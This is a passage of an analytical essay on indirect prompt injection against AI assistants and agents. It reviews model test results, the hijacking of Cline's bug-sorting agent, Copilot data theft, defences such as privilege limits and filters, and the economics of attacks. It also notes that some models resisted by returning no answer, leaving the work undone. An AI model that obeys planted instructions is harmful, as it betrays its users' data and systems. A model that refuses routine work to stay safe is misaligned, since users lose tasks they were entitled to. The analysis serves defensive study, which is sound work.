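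Four of the five models never obeyed. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest, obeyed eight of the 43 attacks (19%), one only in part. That rate is based on one attempt per attack. Even if the 43 were a random sample of such attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 33%.

In seven of the eight cases, the model played an agent that sorts new reports. Such an agent may run thousands of times on a busy project, so a maintainer has good reason to choose a small, cheap model for it. Two of the larger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, resisted partly by returning no answer, in 16 and 22 of the 43 tests respectively. This stopped the attack but left the report unsorted.

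The 19% from the GitHub test is not directly comparable with the 8% from the web test. The GitHub test used real attacks on models that could request actions, while the web test used mostly nonsense and self-promotion on models that could only write summaries. Both tests found the smallest models easiest to mislead.

### Why searching for phrases gives poor results

Three of the searches described here, including Forcepoint's, relied on stock phrases. Nakibly and Babo tested this method on one month of GitHub text with a list of 3,721 phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 were false positives. In 53 of those, the phrase was ordinary English. Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of software meant to catch attacks.

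About half of the web study's matches were genuine, a higher share than on GitHub, probably because GitHub has an unusually large number of people who write about security. But Google too found that most of its initial matches were harmless, and Sewani notes that the phrases in attacks also appear in articles warning about them. Telling them apart requires checking whether the text is hidden and whether it addresses an AI system or quotes an example.

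Phrase searches also miss attacks, since no list can cover every wording, language and encoding. An effective injection may read like ordinary text. Rehberger took control of Claude Computer Use with a short, plainly worded request, and the EchoLeak email passed Microsoft's filter as ordinary correspondence.

The choice of phrases also affects which kinds of injection a study finds. The web study reports that 99% of its injections directly tried to replace the model's task, but many of the phrases on its list were orders to do that, so a high figure was almost guaranteed.

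Searching for hidden text avoids these problems but leaves a large gap, because it misses injections in visible text. The injection that probably began the attack on Cline was in the visible title of a bug report, so Nakibly and Babo's method would not have counted it. Nakibly and Babo also did not examine code or the notes that programmers attach to changes. Their coverage of comments was thin because the archive they used for these had become very incomplete. In August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as their own collection.

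Web archives also omit most pages that require a login, including much of social media, where Google says people have seen injections. Text searches don't find instructions inside images. A hostile site could also show an injection only to AI agents and send everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page.

### What public pages can't show about email

None of the five searches covered private email, which was the starting point for EchoLeak and ReLeak. An attacker who uses a malicious web page has to wait for an agent to visit, and usually can't know whose agent it will be or what it can access. With email, the attacker can choose the recipient, whose assistant may have access to years of correspondence. Someone who wants a particular company's secrets therefore has good reason to use email, where outside researchers can't count the attempts.

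In May 2026, Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) mentioned that researchers had identified phishing campaigns using indirect prompt injection. A search of public web pages would not have found them. These campaigns don't establish that any assistant obeyed the injected instructions, but they are attempts to use the route that worried researchers most.

Security companies that monitor customers' systems can see some of this private traffic, so their figures deserve attention. But outsiders usually can't check those figures, and the companies sell protection against the threat they are measuring. Radware has a similar commercial interest, but Nakibly and Babo published every finding with the reason for its label, so others can dispute the labels.

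Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. Long prompts are more typical of instructions inside documents and web pages, so the company infers that indirect injection was increasing. The inference is reasonable, but length is only an indirect sign, and new customers, a change in the detection software or a few noisy systems could also have raised the number.

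Check Point measured a fivefold rise in long prompts. The company wrote on its blog that the increase was "consistent with" indirect injection becoming routine, but *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, its page promoting the report, announced that indirect prompt injections themselves had risen fivefold.

Evidence from criminal forums is even less direct. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint found sellers on closed forums offering injection tools and services by subscription. These sellers have reason to exaggerate, so their offers don't establish that the tools work.

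## Why fixes closed individual flaws and not the whole class

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, but in late 2026 researchers were still finding new ways to get data out of Copilot. Each fix closed one route and left the model about as vulnerable to injected instructions as before. Programmers also fixed SQL injection flaws one at a time for years, but they eventually got a fix for the whole class.

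### SQL injection and the NCSC's two statements

That remedy is the parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's input separate from the database command. The command is already fixed when the input arrives, so nothing a visitor types can add to it. This holds even for attacks nobody has thought of yet. The application also loses almost no usefulness, because a visitor's name or search term was never meant to be a command.

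Developers were still slow to adopt it. David C writes in the December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. It became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection, this time without an equally dependable remedy.

The NCSC's David C had raised the problem more tentatively on 30 August 2023, writing in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology" and that no surefire mitigation existed yet. His example was a hypothetical bank whose assistant answers customers' questions about their spending. An attacker sends a customer a transaction with an injection in its reference field, and the assistant reads it and transfers the customer's money. David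 C advised organisations to treat language models like unfinished software, and to build systems only where the organisation could accept the worst outcome the model's permissions allowed.

By December 2025 this caution had become an argument based on the fact that models receive instructions and data in a single stream. David C proposed treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. David C concluded that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

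The argument concerns current models and does not rule out building one that keeps instructions and data apart. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI shares the NCSC's pessimism and admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### What the remedies guarantee and what they cost

Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, usually by giving it many examples of attacks. Training lowers the share of attacks that succeed but doesn't guarantee that any particular attack will fail. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether it makes the model worse at routine work. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that training made attacks on Google's Gemini succeed less often without making it less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures for either claim. A model that resists an attack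 can also leave the user's task undone. When Radware replayed GitHub attacks against Claude Opus 5.5, the model returned no answer to about half of them.

Filters act on incoming text before the model reads it. Some block passages that look like injections, while others mark the text as outside material, which Microsoft calls spotlighting. Neither kind is guaranteed to work, because an attacker can always reword the text. David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, and of any claim that a product can "stop" prompt injection.

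Filters can still reduce the risk substantially. VentureBeat reports that Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines a filter with a second program that checks whether the agent is still doing what its user asked, cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public test with 97 tasks. Results vary a lot between versions. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, the company's older safeguards lowered the success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, whereas improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Strict filters also cause false alarms, for instance when a security team's own emails discuss injections.

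Limits on what a system may reach or send still work after an attacker has manipulated the model, because ordinary software enforces them. An agent without a tool for sending email can't send one, however the attack is worded. These limits come closest to the guarantee that parameterised queries give, but they cover only the blocked action and depend on the software working properly, which Copilot's sandbox did not do in the ReLeak tests. They also block legitimate uses of the same action. Blocking images from unknown servers barely reduces an assistant's usefulness, but an assistant that can't send email may not be worth having.

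Requiring human approval guarantees that an agent won't send a message or delete a file until somebody agrees, if the agent can't give the approval itself. But that person may not understand the request. Every request also interrupts someone's work, and people who see dozens a day will probably stop reading them.

Researchers have got past examples of all these defences in real products.

### A design that assumes the model will be deceived

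David C recommends that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X.

The attack on Cline shows what difference this would make. Any GitHub user could file a bug report there, but a stranger had no right to run commands on Cline's build server. Under the rule, the sorting agent would have worked like this:

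1. A bug report arrives, and ordinary software records that a stranger wrote it.
2. Before the model reads the report, the software removes every tool that the stranger could not use, including the command line.
3. The model reads the title and follows the injected instruction.
4. It tries to install the attacker's package and fails, because it no longer has a tool for that.

At worst, the agent posts a misleading comment, which the stranger could have posted anyway. Nobody has to recognise the injection, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker.

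For this to work, the software must track where text came from. If one agent summarises a stranger's email and passes the summary to an agent with full access, the second agent must treat the summary as the stranger's text too. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, got agents in simulated environments to copy injections into email replies, files and Slack posts. Such a copy would seem to the next agent to come from a colleague.

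Microsoft's FIDES system uses information flow control, a method of tracking where data comes from and restricting where it may go. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it prevents indirect injection "deterministically", meaning by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Such rules can stop a forbidden transfer of data, but the model may still treat a false statement in an email as true and repeat it to the user.

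The rule's main drawback is that many useful tasks mix outside text with private data. For example, an employee may want an assistant to answer a customer's email using an internal price list. A strict version of the rule would forbid this, so the employee would have to write the answer or at least approve it.

### Resistance figures from 2026

AI companies publish some of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's cards, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder, and from OpenAI's card for GPT-6. Cross takes the GPT-6 figures from an analysis by the blog CellCog. OpenAI's scores give the share of attacks resisted, so the table shows 100% minus each score.

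| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, against attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
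| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Unconfirmed | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Unconfirmed | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October) | The same | Unconfirmed | 4.20% |

Anthropic has tested newer models since Opus 5. It calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its "most robust model to date" on an external test of indirect injection. The system card for version 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

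Anthropic has made progress on Gray Swan's test, where the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic and OpenAI report different tests, so their figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

A model that scores zero on a test may still be vulnerable. Even if the 129 browsing scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% could plausibly have produced no successes. Opus 4.6 blocked every attack in its coding test, but the later Opus 4.8 let through 2.09% of the adaptive coding attacks that Fable 5 faced. The second test may have been harder, so the newer model was not necessarily weaker.

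PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Some attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its result suggests that a low attack success rate on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

A model's score also doesn't cover the software around it. According to Cross, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in May 2026 in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. An injection could run unauthorised code because of how the framework connected the model's output to tools.

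### How a low rate grows over repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
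| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | Over 99.9% |

The last row uses the rate for a single very strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The measured rates for that model were 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, well below the calculated 99.2%, probably because the attempts were not independent. Attacks succeed early in some scenarios and almost never in others, so further attempts add less than the formula predicts. A real attacker who learns from each failure could exceed the measured rates.

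If attempts were independent, Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt, close to the first row. That is good protection against somebody who tries a few times, but an attacker can also try many victims once each. At an average success rate of 0.1%, emailing the assistants of 10,000 companies would produce about ten successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

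Repeated attempts give defenders a chance to notice an attack. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an injection, and advises organisations to log what the model reads, writes and does with its tools. A series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it works. Logging helps much less when each company sees only one attempt.

### Google's continuous mitigation and the agencies' advice

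Google treats prompt injection as an ongoing problem, not one "you 'solve' and move on" from, as Gavish writes. It defends its office products in a repeating cycle. Staff, automated attack programs and paid outside researchers look for new attacks, and Google also collects published ones. It reproduces each attack, adds it to a catalogue, and uses AI to generate variants. Engineers then retrain the filters and Gemini on these variants, and run simulated attacks with and without each new defence to measure its effect.

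Retraining takes time, so Google first responds to urgent attacks by changing fixed rules, such as which web addresses may appear or which tools may follow one another. It can also block a particular pattern of text, which is quick but narrow, as Microsoft found when Måløy reworded an injection it had blocked. The variants are meant to make the later training cover more than the original attack. Google has not published the resulting success rates, so outsiders can't tell how well this works. Gavish reports a 75% increase in synthetic data production, but that doesn't measure protection.

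Government agencies put more emphasis on restricting agents. On 30 April 2026, CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; NSA, 2026). It covers many risks besides prompt injection. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

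The agencies include filters in their guidance as a partial measure. They also want each agent to have only the privileges its task requires and no way to change them. Researchers exploited agents' ability to change their own privileges in GitHub Copilot and Kiro. The agencies say a person should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. They advise organisations to expand an agent's access gradually and be ready to reverse its actions. They consider existing security tests for agents too immature to rely on, and prioritise containing damage over gains in efficiency.

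Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of what companies already do with agents. An assistant that searches a company's mail and files routinely handles sensitive data, and a coding agent with access to passwords is hardly low-risk. The agencies even suggest that organisations consider whether they could reduce or drop a repetitive task before giving it to an agent.

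## Does the record support the claim that attacks follow deployment?

The agencies have been cautious, but since 2023 companies have given AI assistants more users, more data and more ability to act. If attacks follow deployment, malicious injections should have increased over the same period. The claim is hard to disprove in that form, though, because anyone can call a system valuable after it has been attacked. A fair test needs a definition of "valuable" that doesn't depend on whether the system was attacked.

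### When an injection pays

An attack makes a profit on average if

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of the attempt, including the attacker's time. This isn't enough to make criminals adopt it, because they have other ways to make money. The profit, p × V − C, must also exceed what they could earn from the best alternative, such as phishing, which deceives a person instead of a model. As Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, put it, a real attacker picks the cheaper strategy for reaching an objective.

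Deployment affects both p and V. An email can hijack an assistant only if its recipient uses one, so p rises as more people use assistants. V rises when assistants can reach more private data or do more without asking.

Google published an explanation of this kind with its April 2026 survey of injections on the web. Google argued that attackers weigh costs against benefits, that injection had a reputation as exotic and difficult, and that hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. It thought this could soon change because newer systems are more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and because AI agents lower attackers' costs. It therefore expected more attempts, and more sophisticated ones, "in the near future".

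Greshake and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that injection was attractive because it took little money, skill or knowledge of the model. This probably doesn't conflict with Google's account, because writing an instruction was always easy but getting a useful result from it was difficult. In the formula, C was low from the start, but p × V was also low.

The figures below are illustrative. An attacker sends 10,000 emails and can either plant instructions for AI assistants or try to fool the recipients.

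| | Injection, few assistants | Injection, many assistants | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients whose assistant reads the email | 1% | 50% | Not needed |
| Success rate among those reached | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Successes | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Value of each success | $200 | $500 | $200 |
| Cost of the campaign | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit | $1,000 | $24,000 | $9,000 |

In the first column, injection is profitable, but less so than phishing. In the second, injection is more profitable than phishing even though the models have become ten times harder to fool. The spread of assistants alone would only bring injection level with phishing, at $9,000. The rest of the gain comes from the higher value of each successful attack, for instance because the assistant can now open files as well as summarise email.

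Phishing may improve too. If attackers used AI to tailor their messages and tripled the success rate to 1.5%, phishing would earn $29,000 and overtake injection again. This concern is realistic, since IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) reports that an AI system built and ran an attack that stole thousands of logins in under six hours. AI progress makes assistants worth attacking, but it also makes ordinary methods easier, so deployment could increase for years without injection becoming criminals' first choice.

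In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that criminals had attacked AI systems less than many security leaders expected. The company speculated that criminals had too little incentive to change their methods because deceiving people still worked so well.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) estimates the costs of a related attack, in which somebody posts a false news item for AI trading agents to read. The item contains a lie rather than an instruction, so this isn't strictly prompt injection, but the economics are similar. The paper estimates that the attacker can generate the text for less than a cent. A single false item made a difference of only $30 or $125, depending on whether it was good or bad news. However, false good news could push each agent into positions worth $16,000 to $17,000, and someone who traded ahead of those orders might earn about $10 per agent. A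 single item would then earn $100 if ten agents read the same feed and $100,000 if 10,000 do, assuming the estimate holds at that scale.

### Access, users and privileges

If attacks follow deployment, there should have been little malicious use before assistants had many users and access to something valuable. The order of events fits that prediction. Strangers played with the remote-work Twitter bot in 2022, researchers found the serious flaws over the next three years, and the attack on Cline came in 2026.

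However, the record fits the claim only loosely. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot both had many users and access to private email well before the end of 2024, yet nobody had documented a data theft through either by the end of that year. A supporter of the claim could answer that few ChatGPT users had connected their email, or that phishing was still more profitable, but either answer would need data to support it.

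Copilot is the hardest case for the claim. In the official record of the Copilot vulnerability EchoLeak, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total. Those ratings should have made it very attractive to attackers, but CISA recorded no exploitation.

That damages the claim less than it seems to. The record lists Copilot as a hosted service, and Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when the details came out, so nobody who learned of it from the announcement could use it. Attacks that still worked on the day researchers published them are better tests. Examples are Måløy's on Copilot and PromptArmor's on Atlassian's Rovo, both from the summer of 2026. A documented theft by either method would strongly support the claim.

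Attackers should also prefer the agents with the greatest privileges, because, as Unit 42 notes, an injection can do more when the system that follows it has more privileges. The evidence for this prediction is better. Cline's sorting agent could run commands on a build server, from which an attacker could reach the passwords for publishing software. Attempts to steal were also much more frequent on GitHub, where agents often hold such passwords, than on ordinary web pages.

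But some of the most eager users of injection target systems with almost no privileges. Roughly one résumé in a hundred contains hidden instructions, and the software that reads it may only be able to assign a score. The scam advertisement that Unit 42 found only needed the system to approve it. In both cases the author wants the decision itself and can ask for it with a line of invisible text. Attackers are therefore attracted by the payoff, which high privileges often increase but don't guarantee.

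Some of those who benefit aren't criminals. Alibaba Cloud questioned its customers' agents because such agents had started using its tools. Its customers would not have had these agents a few years earlier.

What the Cline attacker gained is unknown. At the time, Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs considered the overall impact low, partly because the altered package installed OpenClaw without starting its background service (The Hacker News, 2026). If the attacker was a bug hunter, they may have hoped for a reward or a reputation.

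Bounty hunters are numerous enough to matter. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* found signs that three people had attacked the New Relic test repository with different techniques, all apparently seeking bounties. Deployment also gives bounty hunters more to look for, because companies pay for flaws in released products. This supports a broad version of the claim, but it is little help in predicting when thieves will start attacking.

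### How long the attacks took

The last expectation is that delays will get shorter, because early attackers had to wait for suitable products to exist, while attackers today already know how to exploit a new agent when it is released.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues' paper, February 2023 | EchoLeak's publication, June 2025 | About 28 months |
| Greshake and colleagues' paper, February 2023 | Unauthorised Cline release, February 2026 | About 36 months |
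| Cline's sorting agent, 21 December 2025 | First injected bug report, 28 January 2026 | 38 days |
| Cline's sorting agent, 21 December 2025 | Unauthorised Cline release, 17 February 2026 | 58 days |

The long delays, such as the 36 months, begin with an idea, while the short ones, such as the 58 days, begin with a product, so comparing them doesn't show that attacks have become much faster. Most of the 36 months passed before Cline's sorting agent existed.

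The end points also differ. In EchoLeak's case, researchers announced an attack that had worked since January 2025, about 23 months after the paper. Microsoft spent most of the other five months or so on repairs. In Cline's case, an intruder published the release, but could do so only because Cline had deleted the wrong token. The injection had very probably worked by the time Cline made that mistake. The 38 days to the injected bug report are therefore a better measure of how quickly somebody tried the attack.

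Testing whether delays are shrinking requires comparing the 38 days with the same interval for an earlier product. The obvious choice is the Twitter bot of September 2022, which strangers hijacked almost as soon as it appeared. The oldest case is therefore also the fastest, the opposite of what shrinking delays would produce. This is easy to explain, since the trick was in the news and anyone could try it on a public bot for free, but it leaves no evidence of a trend.

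Looking only at attacked agents also creates a bias. If 1,000 projects set up similar sorting agents and an attacker targeted one of them on day 38, again with invented numbers, the average known delay would be 38 days, whether the other 999 agents were attacked the following week or stayed safe for a decade. The medical imaging project nnU-Net had a sorting agent with a flaw very similar to Cline's and no known attacker. A proper estimate would have to include agents like that one and how long each had been running.

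### Rival explanations

Several other things changed between 2022 and 2026, and any of them might have produced a similar history.

**More researchers were looking for attacks.** Wang and colleagues found that published attacks had moved from impractical settings, where the attacker could see inside a bare language model, to practical ones, where the attacker targets a complete agent from outside. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, including Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. All this work would have produced a steep rise in demonstrations and numbered flaws even if no criminal had been interested, so neither is good evidence that attacks follow deployment.

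Hidden text meant to get a fraudulent advertisement approved or money sent to its author is less likely to come from researchers, so it helps distinguish between the two explanations. Such attempts exist, though no victims have been confirmed so far. The Cline attack is less useful for distinguishing between them because the attacker may have been a kind of researcher.

The rules for CVEs changed. In a press release on Business Wire, Aim describes EchoLeak as the first AI vulnerability to get a "no-action CVE" from Microsoft, a number for a flaw that customers don't have to do anything about. Aim had an interest in being first, but its description agrees with the policy change Microsoft had announced a year earlier. So the record of CVEs would have grown anyway. The new rules can't explain the attack on Cline, which seems never to have had a CVE, or the injections on web pages.

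**Researchers published working attacks.** This explanation fits the Cline case. Khan's tests became visible on a public copy of the repository on 2 January 2026, 12 days after Cline set up the agent. The account that attacked Cline appeared 24 days later. Two days after that, it used nearly the same wording on the real repository. Deployment and publication came so close together that nobody can separate their effects. Without the public tests, the attack might have come much later or not at all.

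The publication of attack methods is a poor general explanation for attacks. Greshake and colleagues put all their demonstrations online in 2023 and included the prompts in their paper's appendix, but no wave of thefts followed. Google's survey three years later found no significant number of attacks using the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Publication seems to help mainly attackers who already have a reason to attack.

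Tools for sale may make a bigger difference. The ones Proofpoint found put injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, and cost from about $150 a month. An invitation can enter the victim's calendar without being accepted, so an assistant may read it without the victim doing anything. Proofpoint doubted, though, that an agent would process the text one tool had placed in a PDF. If such tools improve and attacks then rise sharply among companies whose use of agents has hardly changed, the tools would explain more of the rise than deployment does.

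**Defenders became better at detection.** People tend to find more attacks once they start looking for them. Google avoided this problem by running the same scan on several archived editions of the web, so the 32% rise it found is the best evidence that attempts really increased. However, the scan covers only three months, and Google published no counts. The GitHub study found no such rise.

**Nobody can fully fix the flaw**, but that was also true in 2022, so it can't explain why attacks came when they did. It does explain why the danger persists, because each new assistant has the same weakness. The lack of a fix is therefore better seen as a condition for the claim that attacks follow deployment than as a rival explanation. If engineers found a reliable fix and attacks stopped while agents kept spreading, that would show that deployment alone doesn't produce attacks.

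### Attacks that took a different course

Prompt injection is also a biased example, since people write its history because it went from a warning to an incident. Testing a general claim on a case chosen for that reason will confirm the claim. A fair test would start from a list of attacks, such as the eleven major types described in *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), and count how many have occurred in practice. Three other attacks have been studied long enough to compare.

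The first is the adversarial image, a picture with small changes that a person may not notice but that make a model misclassify it. Researchers usually find these changes by computing gradients, which show how the model's output responds to a slight change in each part of the input. This normally requires access to the model's internals. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) lists free toolkits, including CleverHans, Foolbox and one from IBM, that contain dozens of such attack methods for images, text and sound.

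If deployment were enough to bring about attacks, attacks on image classifiers should be common, because the classifiers are widely used and the tools for attacking them are free. But Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in 2022 and found no incidents that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which relied on deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 web pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "actual attackers use simple tactics", and they think this is why security staff have not prioritised defences against sophisticated attacks.

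Two more of their case studies support the same conclusion. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them without immediate feedback. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries to the detector and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of the field. Academic papers usually measure an attack's efficiency by counting queries, which would make the slower team look more efficient. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three reported a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

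The situation seems to have changed little by 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. However, it is repeating an earlier finding by Apruzzese and colleagues, not reporting a new search, and the finding concerns network traffic rather than images.

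Two other papers raised similar doubts. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) urged researchers to start from what attackers do, such as misspelling words to get past a spam filter. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases described as real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and found that some were academics attacking a real product without malice, while others would have gained a real attacker nothing. Descriptions of EchoLeak and ReLeak have the same weakness.

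One reply to the sceptics is that attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes, see which works best and continue from there. This is a good reason for defenders not to feel safe, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' point, which was about what attackers have done.

There is a much better reply for prompt injection, because it is itself a simple tactic that needs no gradients, no access to the model and no special training. Greshake and colleagues made this argument within two months of the sceptics' paper. The small effort required is a good explanation of why prompt injection should reach criminals sooner than adversarial images, and the AI Incident Database now has an entry for the attack on Cline. The earlier search was for a different kind of attack, so this entry doesn't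 contradict it.

The sceptics are still right about a good deal. The attackers had to fool a model only to get into Cline's systems, and they used ordinary methods for the rest of the attack. Attackers also used conventional methods against the AI products in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Apruzzese and colleagues were careful about their own conclusion too. At the end of their conference talk, they asked again whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

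The next comparison is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious samples to a model's training data. An early, loose example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to repeat abuse in 2016. Like the remote-work bot, it attracted pranksters rather than thieves. It is unconfirmed whether criminals have poisoned the training data of a current language model. The attack looks unattractive because the attacker may wait months for a developer to use the data and can't easily tell whether it did. But this explanation comes after the fact, and someone could just as easily have argued that criminals would find it irresistible to poison a model used by a billion people.

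In model extraction, the attacker sends a model a large number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Doubts about this attack are also old. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a paper on designing and evaluating such attacks, cites a 2020 paper on extraction with the phrase "Real Threat or Boogeyman" in its title. OpenAI has since accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't easily check the accusation, but if it is correct, the motive is clear, since a competitor saves part of the cost of developing a model.

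| Attack | Deployed targets | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Assistants and agents | Attempts in the wild and one probable success |
| Adversarial images | Image classifiers | Many demonstrations, no known criminal use of gradients |
| Data poisoning | Models trained on public data | Criminal use against current language models unconfirmed |
| Model extraction | Models that answer the public | Accusations by developers, not independently confirmed |

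Four attacks are too few for statistics, but they are enough to rule out the simplest version of the claim, that deployment alone is enough to bring attacks. Adversarial images had deployed targets and free tools for years, but attackers kept misspelling words instead.

### A version that could fail

The version with costs and alternatives fits both cases, perhaps too easily. It can explain an attack on Cline by the value of its agent, and a lack of theft from Copilot by the higher profits from phishing. Since no one has measured p, V or C for either, the formula could also have fit the reverse result.

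To avoid this, researchers would have to define value in advance, using properties that anyone can check. For example, they could predict that among agents that read text from strangers, those that can publish software, move money or send out private data without approval will receive more malicious attempts than those that can't. They should count an attempt only if it would benefit its author at the expense of the agent's owner, which excludes openly labelled tests.

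Researchers could test this with pairs of decoy agents that look equally prominent but differ in what they appear to be allowed to do. They would record attempted attacks on both agents in each pair for a year, using the same detection method. If the powerful agents attracted no more attacks than the harmless ones, the claim would have failed the test. GitHub would suit this test because a project's configuration is often public there, so attackers can see what its agent is allowed to do. Attackers mostly have to guess what an email agent can do, so a difference would be harder to find there even if the claim were true.

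Google's forecast can be made just as definite. If malicious injections kept growing by 32% every three months, their number would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3). Google could repeat its scan on the February 2027 edition of the archive and publish the counts. A count about three times that of February 2026 would mean the early pace had held. If the count stayed flat while assistants continued to spread, the forecast would look wrong.

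For office assistants, the claim that attacks follow deployment needs a deadline, because otherwise its defenders can always say that attacks haven't happened yet. The claim would have failed for these products, which prompted the warnings of 2023, if by the end of 2028 assistants with access to company mail were more common than today, researchers were still finding zero-click flaws in them, and no investigator had documented a theft. Thefts could also go undetected, so this test would be fair only if Microsoft and other vendors disclosed what they had searched for in their logs.
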